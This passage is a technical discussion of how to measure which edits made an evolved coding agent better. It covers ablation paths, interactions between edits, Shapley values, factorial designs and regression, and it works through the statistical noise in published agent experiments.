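One can also apply the edits to the seed one after another and measure how the score changes, rather than test which edits are necessary. *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation* (Fawcett and Hoos, 2016) developed this approach for software whose settings an automatic tuner had changed. In each round, the procedure tries every remaining change separately and keeps the one that helps most, repeating until it reaches the tuned version. The resulting sequence of changes is called an ablation path. The paper also runs the procedure backwards, from the tuned version to the default, because greedy choices in one direction can miss a better combination.

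Most of the gains came from very few changes. For Spear, a program that solves logical satisfiability problems, the tuner changed 21 of 26 settings and cut the average penalised running time on test problems from 570 seconds to 1.3. Changing only the rule for choosing the next variable cut the time to 1.8 seconds, which accounts for 99.92% of the improvement.

The paths also show how much a change's effect can depend on when it is made. In a planning program called LPG, changing one setting alone, which measures its addition effect, raised the average running time on the training problems from 30 seconds to 403. On the ablation path, the same change came eighth, and the time rose only from 1.12 seconds to 1.13 because the earlier changes had made it harmless.

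For $p$ changes, the procedure has to test up to $p(p+1)/2$ variants. Ten edits to a coding agent would require up to 55 variants, or about $19,000 if each variant runs once on 60 tasks. Fawcett and Hoos reduce the computation with racing, which drops a candidate as soon as a statistical test shows it is worse than the leader. In the Spear experiment, this saved more than three-quarters of the computing time.

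Choosing the best change in each round brings back the winner's curse. If ten edits all do nothing, the best of the ten variants in the first round will still appear to gain about 7 points on 60 tasks. On the path, the whole gain would appear to come from one edit, and the score would probably fall again in the next rounds. Fawcett and Hoos remeasured every step of their paths on separate test problems. For an agent with ten edits, this would mean rerunning only the 11 variants on the path.

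### AHE's component experiment

AHE provides one of the most detailed ablations of an evolved coding agent. The seed agent had only one tool, which ran shell commands. Over ten iterations and about 32 hours, GPT-5.4 rewrote its own harness and tested each version twice on all 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. The best version scored 77.0%, while the seed scored 69.7%.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* then added each of the four evolved parts to the seed on its own. The long-term memory held 12 lessons from earlier failures. The tools had grown into a 1,364-line shell program that showed the agent hints from nearby files. The middleware, code that intervened between the agent's steps, forced a last check before the agent finished. The system prompt had gained 79 lines of general working rules.

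| Version | Score | Change from seed | Easy tasks solved (of 4) | Medium (of 55) | Hard (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 69.7% | | 3.5 | 43 | 15.5 |
| Memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 | 2 | 46 | 19 |
| Tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 | 3 | 48 | 14 |
| Middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 | 4 | 45 | 15 |
| System prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 | 3 | 43 | 14 |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 | 4 | 48.5 | 16 |

The three positive effects add up to 11.1 points, or 8.8 with the system prompt included, but the whole gain is 7.3. The paper concludes that the parts interfere with each other, because memory, middleware and prompt all lead the agent to verify its work and together make it waste turns on repeated checks. It attributes the gain to the memory, tools and middleware, not the prompt.

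The data are too noisy for either conclusion. One task is worth 1.1 points, so the leads over the seed are five tasks for the memory, three for the tools and two for the middleware. The seed and the full harness have half-tasks in their results because they ran twice. The four single-part versions have whole numbers of tasks in every column, so they probably ran once each.

Assuming the same noise ratio as before, one run of 89 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between a single-part version and the seed has a standard error of about 4.3 points. The memory's effect is therefore 1.3 standard errors, and the other three effects are each less than one. Detecting an effect the size of the memory's with 80% power would take about six runs of each version, and detecting one the size of the middleware's would take about 40.

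The evidence for interference is weaker still. The sum of the separate gains counts the seed's error three times, once for each part, so its 3.8-point excess over the full gain has a standard error of about 8 points. The paper also cites the hard tasks, where memory alone beat the full harness, but the difference was three tasks out of 30, and memory alone solved two fewer of the four easy tasks. Interference is plausible, but additive effects would also fit these results.

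Even the 7.3-point gain is about two standard errors, and it comes from the best of several versions tested on the same tasks. If ten equally good harnesses had each been run twice, the best would have scored almost 4 points above its true level by luck.

The experiment measures only the effect of adding parts to the seed, and more runs would not change that. According to the paper, the rules in the system prompt depend on the other parts to be carried out, so the prompt could do nothing for the seed and still be valuable in the final harness. Testing this would require only one more version, the full harness without the system prompt.

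### Ablating the search instead of the edits

Papers on evolved agents often include an "ablation" that removes part of the search procedure and reruns the search. The two baselines in the DGM paper are examples. In one, the seed agent wrote every edit, so better agents couldn't use their improved skills to modify themselves. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. Zhang and colleagues also tested a greedy version that kept the archive but always chose the top scorer as the parent.

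| Search | Best on SWE-bench | Best on Polyglot | Agents able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Seed writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Top scorer always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

Without the archive, the search ended at 14.0% on Polyglot, the same score as the seed. One bad edit can hold back everything after it when there is no earlier agent to return to. The full DGM's lead over the version in which the seed writes every edit suggests that later agents were better at modifying code. They did produce more working children, which gave the full DGM about 41 candidates on SWE-bench, compared with 26 for that version. But the extra candidates would raise the best score by only about a point through luck.

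Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where the standard deviation was 2.3 points. If the other searches vary as much, the 10-point gap on Polyglot is about three standard errors. There is no such estimate for SWE-bench. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) ran every version of its search three times to measure this variation, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

These comparisons still don't show which edits improved the score, because the archive could be essential for finding a good agent even if half of that agent's edits are useless.

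Search procedures also have dependencies. *MetaVideoAgent* (2026) describes a system that reviews failures, diagnoses their causes and sometimes does further research before editing a video-analysis agent. Removing only the review was "not a well-defined intervention" because the later stages use its output, so the experiment removed all three stages. Without them, the agent's score on 119 held-out questions fell from 42.9% to 22.7% after the first edit and then recovered unevenly, while the complete system reached 59.7%. The comparison measures only the stages' combined effect, so it can't show whether the diagnosis would have been worthwhile without the research.

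## Edits whose effects depend on one another

The parts of AHE's harness added more points separately than together, which could mean that they interfere with each other or could just be noise. To find out whether two edits, A and B, interact, a researcher needs the expected scores of four agents: the seed, the seed with A, the seed with B, and the seed with both. The epistasis between the edits is

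$$\varepsilon = f(AB) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{seed}).$$

If B adds as many points to an agent that has A as it adds to the seed, $\varepsilon$ is zero. In an agent with only these two edits, $\varepsilon$ equals B's removal effect minus B's addition effect. It also equals A's removal effect minus A's addition effect.

### Redundancy, synergy and sign epistasis

Two hypothetical agents, again without noise, show how misleading a single ablation can be.

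| | Seed | A only | B only | Both | Epistasis | Addition effects (A, B) | Removal effects (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks | 40 | 50 | 50 | 52 | −8 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Log and blocker | 40 | 38 | 40 | 55 | +17 | −2, 0 | 15, 17 |

In the first agent, edit A runs the project's tests before the agent finishes, and edit B has a second model review the patch. The edits are redundant because the two checks catch mostly the same mistakes, so either one brings most of the benefit. A developer who removes only A, then only B, will see the score fall by just 2 points each time and may decide that neither matters, but removing both would lower it by 12 points.

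In the second agent, edit A logs every change the agent makes to a database, and edit B blocks any change that is already in the log. A alone lowers the score by 2 points because logging uses up turns. B alone does nothing because there is no log to check. Together they raise the score by 15 points, more than the sum of their separate effects, which is called synergy. Edit A also shows sign epistasis, meaning that whether it helps or harms depends on which other edits are present. A test that added each edit to the seed separately would reject both.

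Removing parts one at a time can understate the importance of a group whose members can substitute for one another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this in GPT-2 small, an early language model in which some attention heads (small units that move information between words) take over when others fail. Disabling eleven related heads together lowered the model's performance measure by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects, 0.67. For a random group of the same size, the sum of the separate effects roughly matched the effect of disabling the heads together.

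The value of $\varepsilon$ also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose two edits each halve the number of failed tasks, whatever else the agent contains. Starting from a seed that solves 20%, either edit alone reaches 60% and both reach 80%, so $\varepsilon$ is −20 points even though neither edit changes how the other works. The two checks in the table still overlap when their effects are measured as proportional cuts in failures. Each cuts failures by a sixth, from 60 to 50, so if they worked independently the agent with both would score about 58, not 52.

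A positive $\varepsilon$ does not necessarily mean that the edits improved the agent, as Zhou and colleagues point out in their survey of self-evolving coding agents. If the seed scores 40, each edit alone gives 30, and both together give 35, then $\varepsilon$ is +15, but the final agent is worse than the seed.

### Five mutations in every possible order

Epistasis can strongly restrict a search, as biologists have shown by testing every combination of a set of mutations. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations in a bacterial gene for an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Stopping the bacteria takes 0.088 micrograms per millilitre of the antibiotic cefotaxime without the mutations and 4,100 with all five. The researchers built all 32 combinations and measured the resistance of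 each.

Five mutations can accumulate in 120 different orders. If natural selection keeps a mutation only when it raises resistance, 102 of those orders are ruled out, because four of the five mutations fail to raise resistance in some combinations. One of these four, M182T, raised resistance in 8 of the 16 combinations of the other mutations, lowered it in 3 and made no clear difference in 5. By itself, M182T changed the dose from 0.088 to 0.063, which was not a significant difference. In bacteria that already had G238S, it raised the dose from 1.4 to 32. G238S makes the enzyme better at destroying the drug but less stable, and M182T restores the stability.

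Weinreich and colleagues estimate that half of all evolutionary runs would follow just four of the 18 open orders if every helpful mutation were equally likely to spread, and just two if mutations with larger benefits were more likely to spread.

*In the Light of Evolution* (2009) explains that one can always improve a protein by adding one helpful mutation after another if there is no epistasis. Epistasis may make some improvements reachable only through neutral or harmful steps. These five mutations didn't require such steps, since at least one helpful mutation was available at every point. But a search that rejected M182T after testing it alone would have lost a useful mutation, and an agent search that discards every child scoring below its parent can lose a useful edit in the same way.

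### Averaging over orders: the Shapley value

The lineage of an evolved agent records only one order of edits, and another run might have found the same edits in a different order. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging each edit's contribution over all possible orders. With the two checks, whichever edit comes first adds 10 points and the other adds 2, so each gets 6. In the agent with the log and blocker, A adds −2 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, for an average of 6.5. B adds 0 if it comes first and 17 if it comes second, for an average of 8.5.

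For $n$ edits, the Shapley value of edit $e$ is

$$\phi_e = \sum_{S \subseteq E \setminus \{e\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{e\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the number of points $e$ adds to an agent that already has the edits in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the edits in $S$ come before $e$.

*AgentSHAP* (2025), which applies the method to an agent's tools, lists four axioms that only this formula satisfies:

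- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole gain, $f(E) - f(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two edits that contribute equally to every combination get equal values.
- Null player: an edit that never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum or average of several parts, so are the values. An edit's value on a benchmark is therefore the average of its values on the individual tasks.

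Removal and addition effects fail the first of these requirements. For the two checks, the total gain is 12 points, but the removal effects add up to 4 points and the addition effects to 20.

If one accepts the axioms, the average determines how to divide the gain, but it doesn't show how the edits work together. Two independent edits worth 6 points each would have the same Shapley values as the two redundant checks, but removing one of the independent edits would lower the score by 6 points, whereas removing one of the checks lowers it by 2. The log's value of 6.5 also doesn't show that the log is harmful by itself. For two edits, reporting $\varepsilon$ as well lets the reader recover both effects, because the addition effect is $\phi - \varepsilon/2$ and the removal effect is $\phi + \varepsilon/2$. For the log, these are 6.5 − 8.5 = −2 and 6.5 + 8.5 = 15.

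With more edits, the epistasis between A and B can itself depend on which others are present. A Shapley interaction index averages it over those backgrounds. The Harsanyi dividend instead isolates the effect that appears only when a whole group is present, after subtracting the dividends of all its smaller groups. For three edits it is

$$f(ABC) - f(AB) - f(AC) - f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) - f(\varnothing).$$

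An edit's Shapley value is its own dividend plus an equal share of the dividend of every group it belongs to. Each of the two checks has a dividend of 10, and half of their joint dividend of −8 is −4, so each check's Shapley value is again 10 − 4 = 6.

### Measured interactions in language-model agents

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components: a planning instruction, an interface for using tools, a working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step. The components were handwritten, not evolved, but their effects also depend on one another. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

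The bare agent scored 0.047, and the agent with all five components scored 0.210. The addition and removal effects below follow from Liu's scores for the individual combinations.

| Component | Addition effect | Removal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
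| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |
| Sum | +0.283 | +0.204 | +0.164 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the gain of 0.163, apart from rounding. Memory appears to help the bare agent and harm the full one. The Shapley value for reasoning is lower than both of its other effects because reasoning did badly when the agent had some, but not all, of the other components. For instance, adding reasoning to an agent that had only tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217.

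The largest interaction was among tools, reasoning and reflection. Adding either reasoning or reflection to the tools-only agent lowered its score by about 0.07, but adding both lowered it by only 0.013, so their epistasis was +0.126. In agents without tools, the epistasis between reasoning and reflection was −0.048. The difference between the two values is the three-way dividend, which Liu reports as 0.175 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.352) and calls exploratory.

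These figures come from one run of each of the 32 combinations. Liu repeated 16 of them, and the repeats weaken this result. Over ten runs, the tools-only agent averaged 0.233 instead of 0.284, and the epistasis between reasoning and reflection in agents with tools shrank from 0.126 to 0.045. The smaller value is about two standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence for an interaction that stood out as the largest of many. Liu's example of a sign change has a similar problem. In single runs, adding reasoning to an agent with planning, tools and reflection raised its score by 0.094 to 0.254, but the resulting agent averaged only 0.170 over ten runs. There is better support for the finding that the tools-only agent beat the agent with all five components, by 0.233 to 0.177 over ten runs.

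Liu also finds that a model with no interactions predicts the 32 scores better than one that includes all pairwise interactions. This is weaker evidence for independent effects than it seems, because whether an agent has tools accounts for about 86% of the variance in the scores. A model can therefore fit well while missing how the other four components interact.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the combination of tools, reasoning and reflection did best, with 43% correct. Tools alone scored 22%, and all five components together scored 24%. Tools with reflection scored 33%, so on these figures a search that adds one component at a time could have reached the best combination, although Liu argues that it would get stuck at tools alone.

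The evidence for redundancy is stronger. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.2 agent translate 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. They tested all eight combinations of three tools: error messages from the Lean compiler, a search for existing definitions, and first drafts from a specialised model. The table gives the percentage of faithful translations.

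| | No other tool | Drafts | Search | Drafts and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without compiler feedback | 19.75 | 24.50 | 33.00 | 36.00 |
| With compiler feedback | 61.25 | 58.75 | 62.00 | 60.50 |

Averaged over agents with and without drafts, search added 12.4 points without compiler feedback but only 1.2 points with it. The epistasis is −11.1 points, more than three standard errors from zero even if the eight scores are treated as independent. This is probably because compiler errors reveal much of the same information about names and types as search does. Search also cut the number of compiler calls by 30% in agents without drafts, a benefit the score doesn't measure.

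The table's score for the agent with no tools needs caution because that agent answered once, while the others worked in a loop. Adding any first tool therefore also added the loop, which could exaggerate the redundancy. The comparison among agents that all had drafts avoids this problem and still gives −9.75 points.

Drafts raised the score by 3.9 points when the agent had no feedback and lowered it by 2.0 points when it did. This looks like sign epistasis, and Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues suggest that the drafts may anchor the agent on a poor first attempt. However, the 2.0-point loss is less than one standard error, so the drafts may just be useless once the agent has feedback.

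Synergy can occur among skills, the reusable instructions that some agents collect. In *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a skill called "insert" contributed 0.084 to the score with the whole collection present, but only 0.018 without a skill for capturing contextual relationships. The pair's epistasis was therefore +0.066 with the other skills in place.

*HookEvo* (2026) may have found a much larger case on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based world. The score rose by 6 points when the search could edit other harness components independently as well as the skill text, and by another 62 when it could connect the components. The connected harness could read the agent's inventory and stop the agent from leaving before it had picked up the object it needed. Neither an inventory record nor a simple check on commands could do this alone. But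 the wider search could also write new code, so the 62 points don't measure the epistasis between two fixed edits. Measuring that would require testing the inventory record and the check separately.

Edits to distant parts of a harness can interact because later stages work with what earlier ones produce. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) counted how many answers each edit changed in an agent that answers questions about videos. The median was 50 when the search could edit the whole harness and 10 when it could edit only one family of components. Even edits touching at most one family changed about 48 answers on average in the full harness. To limit such interference during a search, *HarnessCompass* (2026) evolves code components and written guidance separately, then merges the useful edits and deletes those that overlap.

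### Agents that nobody would build

A developer might object that Shapley values mostly describe useless agents. In an agent with ten edits, the effect of removing an edit from the full agent gets only a tenth of the weight in that edit's Shapley value. The rest of the weight goes to the edit's effects in agents that lack at least one other edit, many of which nobody would want to use.

Liu's experiment shows that this can change the results. The tool interface included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it were handicapped from the start. Any given component is added before the tools in half of all orders, and in those orders the Shapley value counts its effect on a handicapped agent. When the values are recalculated from the same scores with tools always present, reasoning gets +0.012, reflection −0.007, planning −0.035 and memory −0.044. Memory replaces planning as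 the most harmful component, and reflection changes from positive to negative.

The objection is right if the developer only wants to know whether to delete an edit from the finished agent, which the removal effect measures and the Shapley value doesn't. But dividing the whole gain means counting every step from the seed to the final agent, including those through partial agents. Counting only the last step of each path would leave 8 of the 12 points from the two checks unexplained. A researcher can reduce the problem by treating essential parts as always present, as in the recalculation above, and by leaving out orders that the dependencies between edits make impossible. These choices affect the result, so the researcher should make them before seeing the scores.

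*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to avoid hypothetical variants by assigning credit from the one run that took place. The paper tests whether this agrees with Shapley values in a medical workflow where three agents solve separate subproblems and don't affect each other's work. Removal effects, addition effects and Shapley values are all the same when there are no interactions, so agreement in that setting can't show that the method correctly credits redundant or synergistic edits.

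Shapley values also depend on what replaces a missing part. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided agents into four modules (planning, reasoning, action and reflection) and tested all 16 combinations of running each module on a default model or a stronger one. On a robot cooperation task, replacing Llama 3 8B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four modules raised the reward from 8.9% to 92.6%. Reasoning had a Shapley value of 38.8 points, action 31.9, planning 11.4 and reflection 1.7.

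The values changed when the researchers switched the default model to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the ranking of tested models by reasoning value, 92% of pairs kept their order, but in the ranking by reflection value only 58% did, not much better than chance. Ablation results may likewise depend on the choice of neutral stand-in.

### The cost of measuring interactions

Ten edits make 1,024 combinations. At the DGM's cost of $350 per 60 tasks, running each combination once would cost about $358,000, so exact Shapley values are practical only for a few large components. *AEL* (2026) describes an evolving agent that can periodically test all eight combinations of its planner, tools and memory, although its main configuration gives each a third of the credit. *CoReMem* (2026) divides a coding agent's memory into a few types of content. Recorded commands had a Shapley value of 3.09 steps saved, repository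 content 2.67 and tests 2.40, while the agent's reasoning text had a negative value.

Measuring one interaction is cheaper but still takes many runs. If four independent scores each have a standard error of $\sigma$, $\varepsilon$ has a variance of $4\sigma^2$ and a standard error of $2\sigma$. A removal or addition effect uses only two scores, so its standard error is about $1.4\sigma$. For one run of 60 tasks, $\sigma$ was estimated earlier at 4.6 points, which gives $\varepsilon$ a standard error of 9.2 points. Detecting the interaction of −8 points between the two checks with 80% power would take about ten runs of each of the four agents and cost roughly $15,000, four times as much as detecting a removal effect of the same size.

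Testing every pair of ten edits in the seed requires 56 agents: the seed, ten with one edit and 45 with two. If none of the pairs interact, about two would still appear to interact by chance in a test at the 5% level. Testing only pairs would also miss the three-way interaction that Liu describes.

Testing only some combinations of edits can save money if they are chosen carefully. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied four components of an agent that prepares input files for a geophysics simulator. It started with 8 of the 16 combinations, those with an even number of components, so that interactions between pairs wouldn't distort the estimate of each component's average effect. Document retrieval lowered the score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other three effects were no larger than 0.011. But some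 interactions can't be distinguished using these eight scores, because an interaction between retrieval and the final file check would change them in exactly the same way as one between the validation tool and memory.

For larger numbers of edits, researchers estimate Shapley values by sampling. They draw a random order, add the edits to the seed one at a time, record the change in score at each step, and repeat with new orders. The average change for each edit approaches its Shapley value. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested sampling on simulations with four agents and five time steps, which give 20 actions to credit and over a million combinations of them. With 1,000 samples, the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact values was typically above 0.99. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest values, however, so the estimates of small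 ones could still be badly wrong.

Sampling also saves less money when every score is noisy. The main expense is running new variants on the benchmark, not the arithmetic, as *SkillShapley* (2026) notes for the steps of an agent's skill. Testing twenty random orders of ten edits would require running up to 180 partial agents, plus the seed and the final variant, for about $64,000. Noise between runs alone would give each Shapley value a standard error of about 1.5 points, and differences between orders would add to it. Even running all 1,024 combinations once each would leave a standard error of about 1 point, as large as the average gain per edit in the DGM's run.

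## Gains spread over many small edits

Suppose a search has raised an agent's score from 42.5% to 57.5% through 30 edits worth half a point each. By the power formula for unpaired runs, about 175 runs each of the seed and the final variant give an 80% chance of detecting the whole gain. Detecting an effect 30 times smaller takes 900 times as many runs, so at a 50% pass rate a test of one edit needs about 157,000 runs with the edit and as many without it. Even if all 30 tests share the same comparison agent, the experiment takes 31 × 157,000 runs, or close to 4.9 million. At the DGM's cost per task, that would be about $28 million.

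### Varying all the edits at once

A factorial experiment needs far fewer runs because it varies every edit at the same time. With two edits, A and B, the researcher tests the seed, A alone, B alone, and both together. The average score of the two agents with A, minus the average of the two without it, estimates A's effect. Grouping the same four scores by B instead estimates B's effect.

With 30 edits, a balanced design includes each edit in half of the runs and each pair of edits in a quarter of them. Each estimate still compares 157,000 runs with the edit to 157,000 without it, but all 30 estimates use the same runs, so the whole experiment takes about 314,000.

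Thirty edits have over a billion combinations, but a balanced design needs only a few of them. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (Chang and Li, 2026) describes a family of designs that need few variants, including versions with 8, 16, 32 or 64. In these versions, any two effects are either separate or impossible to tell apart. Thirty-two variants with 9,800 runs each would be enough for 30 edits, but each edit's estimate would also include the interactions between 14 pairs of other edits. A suitable set of 64 variants with 4,900 runs each keeps those interactions out of the estimates with the same total number of runs.

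The calculation assumes that runs are independent. A temporary fault at the model provider would violate this if it mostly affected variants with a certain edit, so running the variants in random order is safer. The calculation also assumes that the effects add up. The factorial measures each edit with about half the others present, whereas the removal effect is measured with all 29 others present and the addition effect with none. If edits interact, the three numbers can differ. To get closer to the removal effect, a researcher could include each edit in 90% of the runs, but the small group without the edit would raise the total to about 870,000.

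Ho and colleagues used this kind of design for their simulator agent and ran each variant three times. Judging by the variation between runs, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.009. The loss from document retrieval is four times that, but the other three effects are about one standard error from zero. Two of the components also run the same file checker, one when the agent asks for it and one before the agent finishes, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

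### Testing edits in groups

Groups of edits have larger effects, which take far fewer runs to measure. If the researcher divides the 30 edits into five groups of six, each group adds 3 points, and a factorial over the five groups takes about 8,700 runs.

| What the experiment measures | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole gain | 350 | $2,000 |
| Five groups of six edits, factorial | 8,700 | $51,000 |
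| All 30 edits, factorial | 314,000 | $1.8 million |
| All 30 edits, one at a time | 4.9 million | $28 million |

Each group should make sense on its own, so that a result can read "the changes to file handling add about 3 points". Splitting a group afterwards to credit individual edits means measuring half-point effects again, with the extra benchmark runs that requires.

Group tests also fail when good and bad edits cancel out. Zhou and colleagues found both kinds in SmartWay, another of their evolved agents. Adding a critic that checks whether the agent has arrived raised the success rate by 1.0 point, while adding a vote over three samples lowered it by 7.0 points. Someone who tested the two together would probably have discarded both.

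### Screening designs

Screening designs look for the important factors among many candidates and rely on effect sparsity, the assumption that only a few factors matter. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) sets up such an experiment with 15 prompt components, such as worked examples and instructions to check the answer. Language models follow instructions less reliably when a prompt contains many, so each prompt had exactly three components. There are 455 such prompts, and the budget covered 21. Each component therefore appears in about four prompts, and at least 42 of the 105 possible pairs never appear together.

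Xie and colleagues analyse such data with the lasso, a regression that sets small effects to exactly zero. Their simulations assume that only a handful of factors have any effect, which is not true of the 30-edit agent. With too few runs, the lasso would drop most of the agent's edits and overstate the effects of the rest, which would be the ones with the luckiest scores. The gain would then appear to come from a few strong edits.

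### Regression over the archive

The archive already contains scores for many combinations of edits, so analysing it requires no new runs. Let $s_i$ be the score of variant $i$, and let $x_{ie}$ be 1 if the variant contains edit $e$ and 0 if it doesn't. Ridge regression chooses the effects $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \Bigl(s_i - \beta_0 - \sum_e \beta_e x_{ie}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_e \beta_e^2.$$

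The last term shrinks the effects towards zero, which stops noise from producing large estimates.

An archive usually has too few runs to detect half-point effects. With 80 variants and 60 runs each, there are 4,800 runs, and even if every edit were perfectly balanced across them, each estimated effect would have a standard error of about 1.4 points before shrinkage. Shrinkage reduces the noise, but the estimates then depend mostly on the value they are shrunk towards. Shrinking towards zero makes every edit look nearly useless, while shrinking towards the average gives each edit about half a point whether or not their effects are equal.

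The edits in an archive are also unbalanced, because children inherit their parents' edits. If edit 8 appeared in a variant that already had edits 1 to 7, and all its descendants kept them, the archive has no scores for edit 8 without edits 1 to 7. Ridge regression gives equal credit to edits that always occur together, whatever each one did. High-scoring agents also get more children, so a useless edit in a good agent spreads to many other good agents.

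It can even be unclear whether a variant contains a given edit. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs in which language models evolved programs for mathematics and programming contests. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. The lineage from the seed to the best program was short, with a median of four steps in the contest tasks and six in mathematics. About two-thirds of all mutations combined at least two kinds of change. To get 30 edits from such a lineage, one would have to split a few large mutations whose parts were always introduced together.

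### Code features and fitness in LLaMEA-SAGE

Programs with no edits in common can still share general features, such as length, so a regression on these features can learn from all of them. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to guide a search in which a language model writes optimisation algorithms, programs that look for the lowest value of a mathematical function. The system computes features of every program in the archive, including its size, its number of parameters and its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code. It trains a model made of many small decision trees to predict a program's score from these features. A method called SHAP, based on Shapley values, divides the prediction among the features. The system picks the feature with the largest share and prompts the language model to increase or decrease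 it in the next program.

The advice was almost always to increase something, most often cyclomatic complexity or the number of parameters. But making code more complex won't necessarily raise its score. Wrapping a line in a condition that is always true, for example, raises cyclomatic complexity without changing what the program does. The language model usually made a program more complex when asked to refine it, and almost always wrote a simpler one when asked for a new program. Complex programs had therefore often been through more rounds of refinement, which could explain their higher scores. SHAP explains the prediction model's output, not why a program works. Van Stein and colleagues do not claim that the correlations are causal, and they warn that the preference for complexity is specific to the benchmark.

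The guided search improved faster than the unguided one at first, but the two ended at similar scores, and the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). With five pairs of runs, the two-sided test could not have reached the 5% level, because its smallest possible p-value was 0.0625. Even a significant result would have shown that the guidance helps, not that complexity does. Testing complexity itself would require randomly choosing whether to ask for more or less of it in each edit to the same parent, then comparing the children.

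Features of a program's behaviour have similar problems. Van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, found that better optimisation algorithms converged faster and stagnated less. Their score rewards fast convergence, which explains part of this association. The best of their six search setups used a prompt that asked the language model to simplify the code, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more complex code generally performs better.

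### Small sufficient subsets

When crediting each edit is impractical, a researcher can look for a small set of edits that keeps most of the gain. Liou, Awan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization*, did this for a gene-sequence program that an evolutionary tool had made 28.9% faster with 1,394 edits. They went through the edits one at a time and discarded each one whose removal slowed the program by less than 1%, given those already discarded. The 17 remaining edits still made the program 28% faster. Five of them worked independently, and the other 12 depended on one another.

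With a cutoff of one point per edit, the procedure would discard all 30 edits in the 30-edit agent and lose the entire gain, because each removal lowers the score by only half a point. Liou and colleagues could rule this out because they measured what remained at the end. Limiting the total loss is safer. Keeping 90% of the 30-edit agent's gain takes 27 edits, which would show that the gain is spread out.

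*SHARP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case in OpenHands, a general-purpose agent with 27 removable modules. It solved 29.44% of a sample of tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, and 14.44% with all the modules removed. Together the modules added 15 points, like the 30 edits in the example, but with only three of them the agent solved 35.00%. Assuming 180 runs of each version, which fits the percentages, the three-module version's lead over the full harness is only about one standard error, and this version was also the best of several. Its lead over the agent with no modules is more than four standard errors, so there is good evidence that three modules are enough.

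Some of the other 24 modules may do the same job as the three that remained, so they aren't necessarily useless. Which modules remain also depends on the rule for removing them. On a shopping benchmark where another harness scored 75.8%, Gao and colleagues' agent scored 74.9% with five modules that seemed important for the score, but 63.3% with four that seemed important for saving tokens. Each version ran only once per task.

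### Edits that do nothing

The example assumes that all 30 edits help, but 15 edits worth one point and 15 worth nothing would produce the same gain. Useless edits are common in software. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues randomly copied, deleted and swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, changing only code that the tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all their tests, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2%. Weak tests explain only part of this. The researchers examined 35 such mutations of a simple sorting program by hand, and every version still sorted correctly. Some mutations changed only the spacing of the output, while others repeated a calculation or altered a variable that no longer mattered.

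Neutral edits can also build up. Schulte and colleagues accumulated 250 neutral edits in another sorting program, which started with only 175 lines of assembly code. Language models edit code deliberately, so their share of neutral edits may be quite different, but a search that keeps children without requiring a higher score can still accumulate them.

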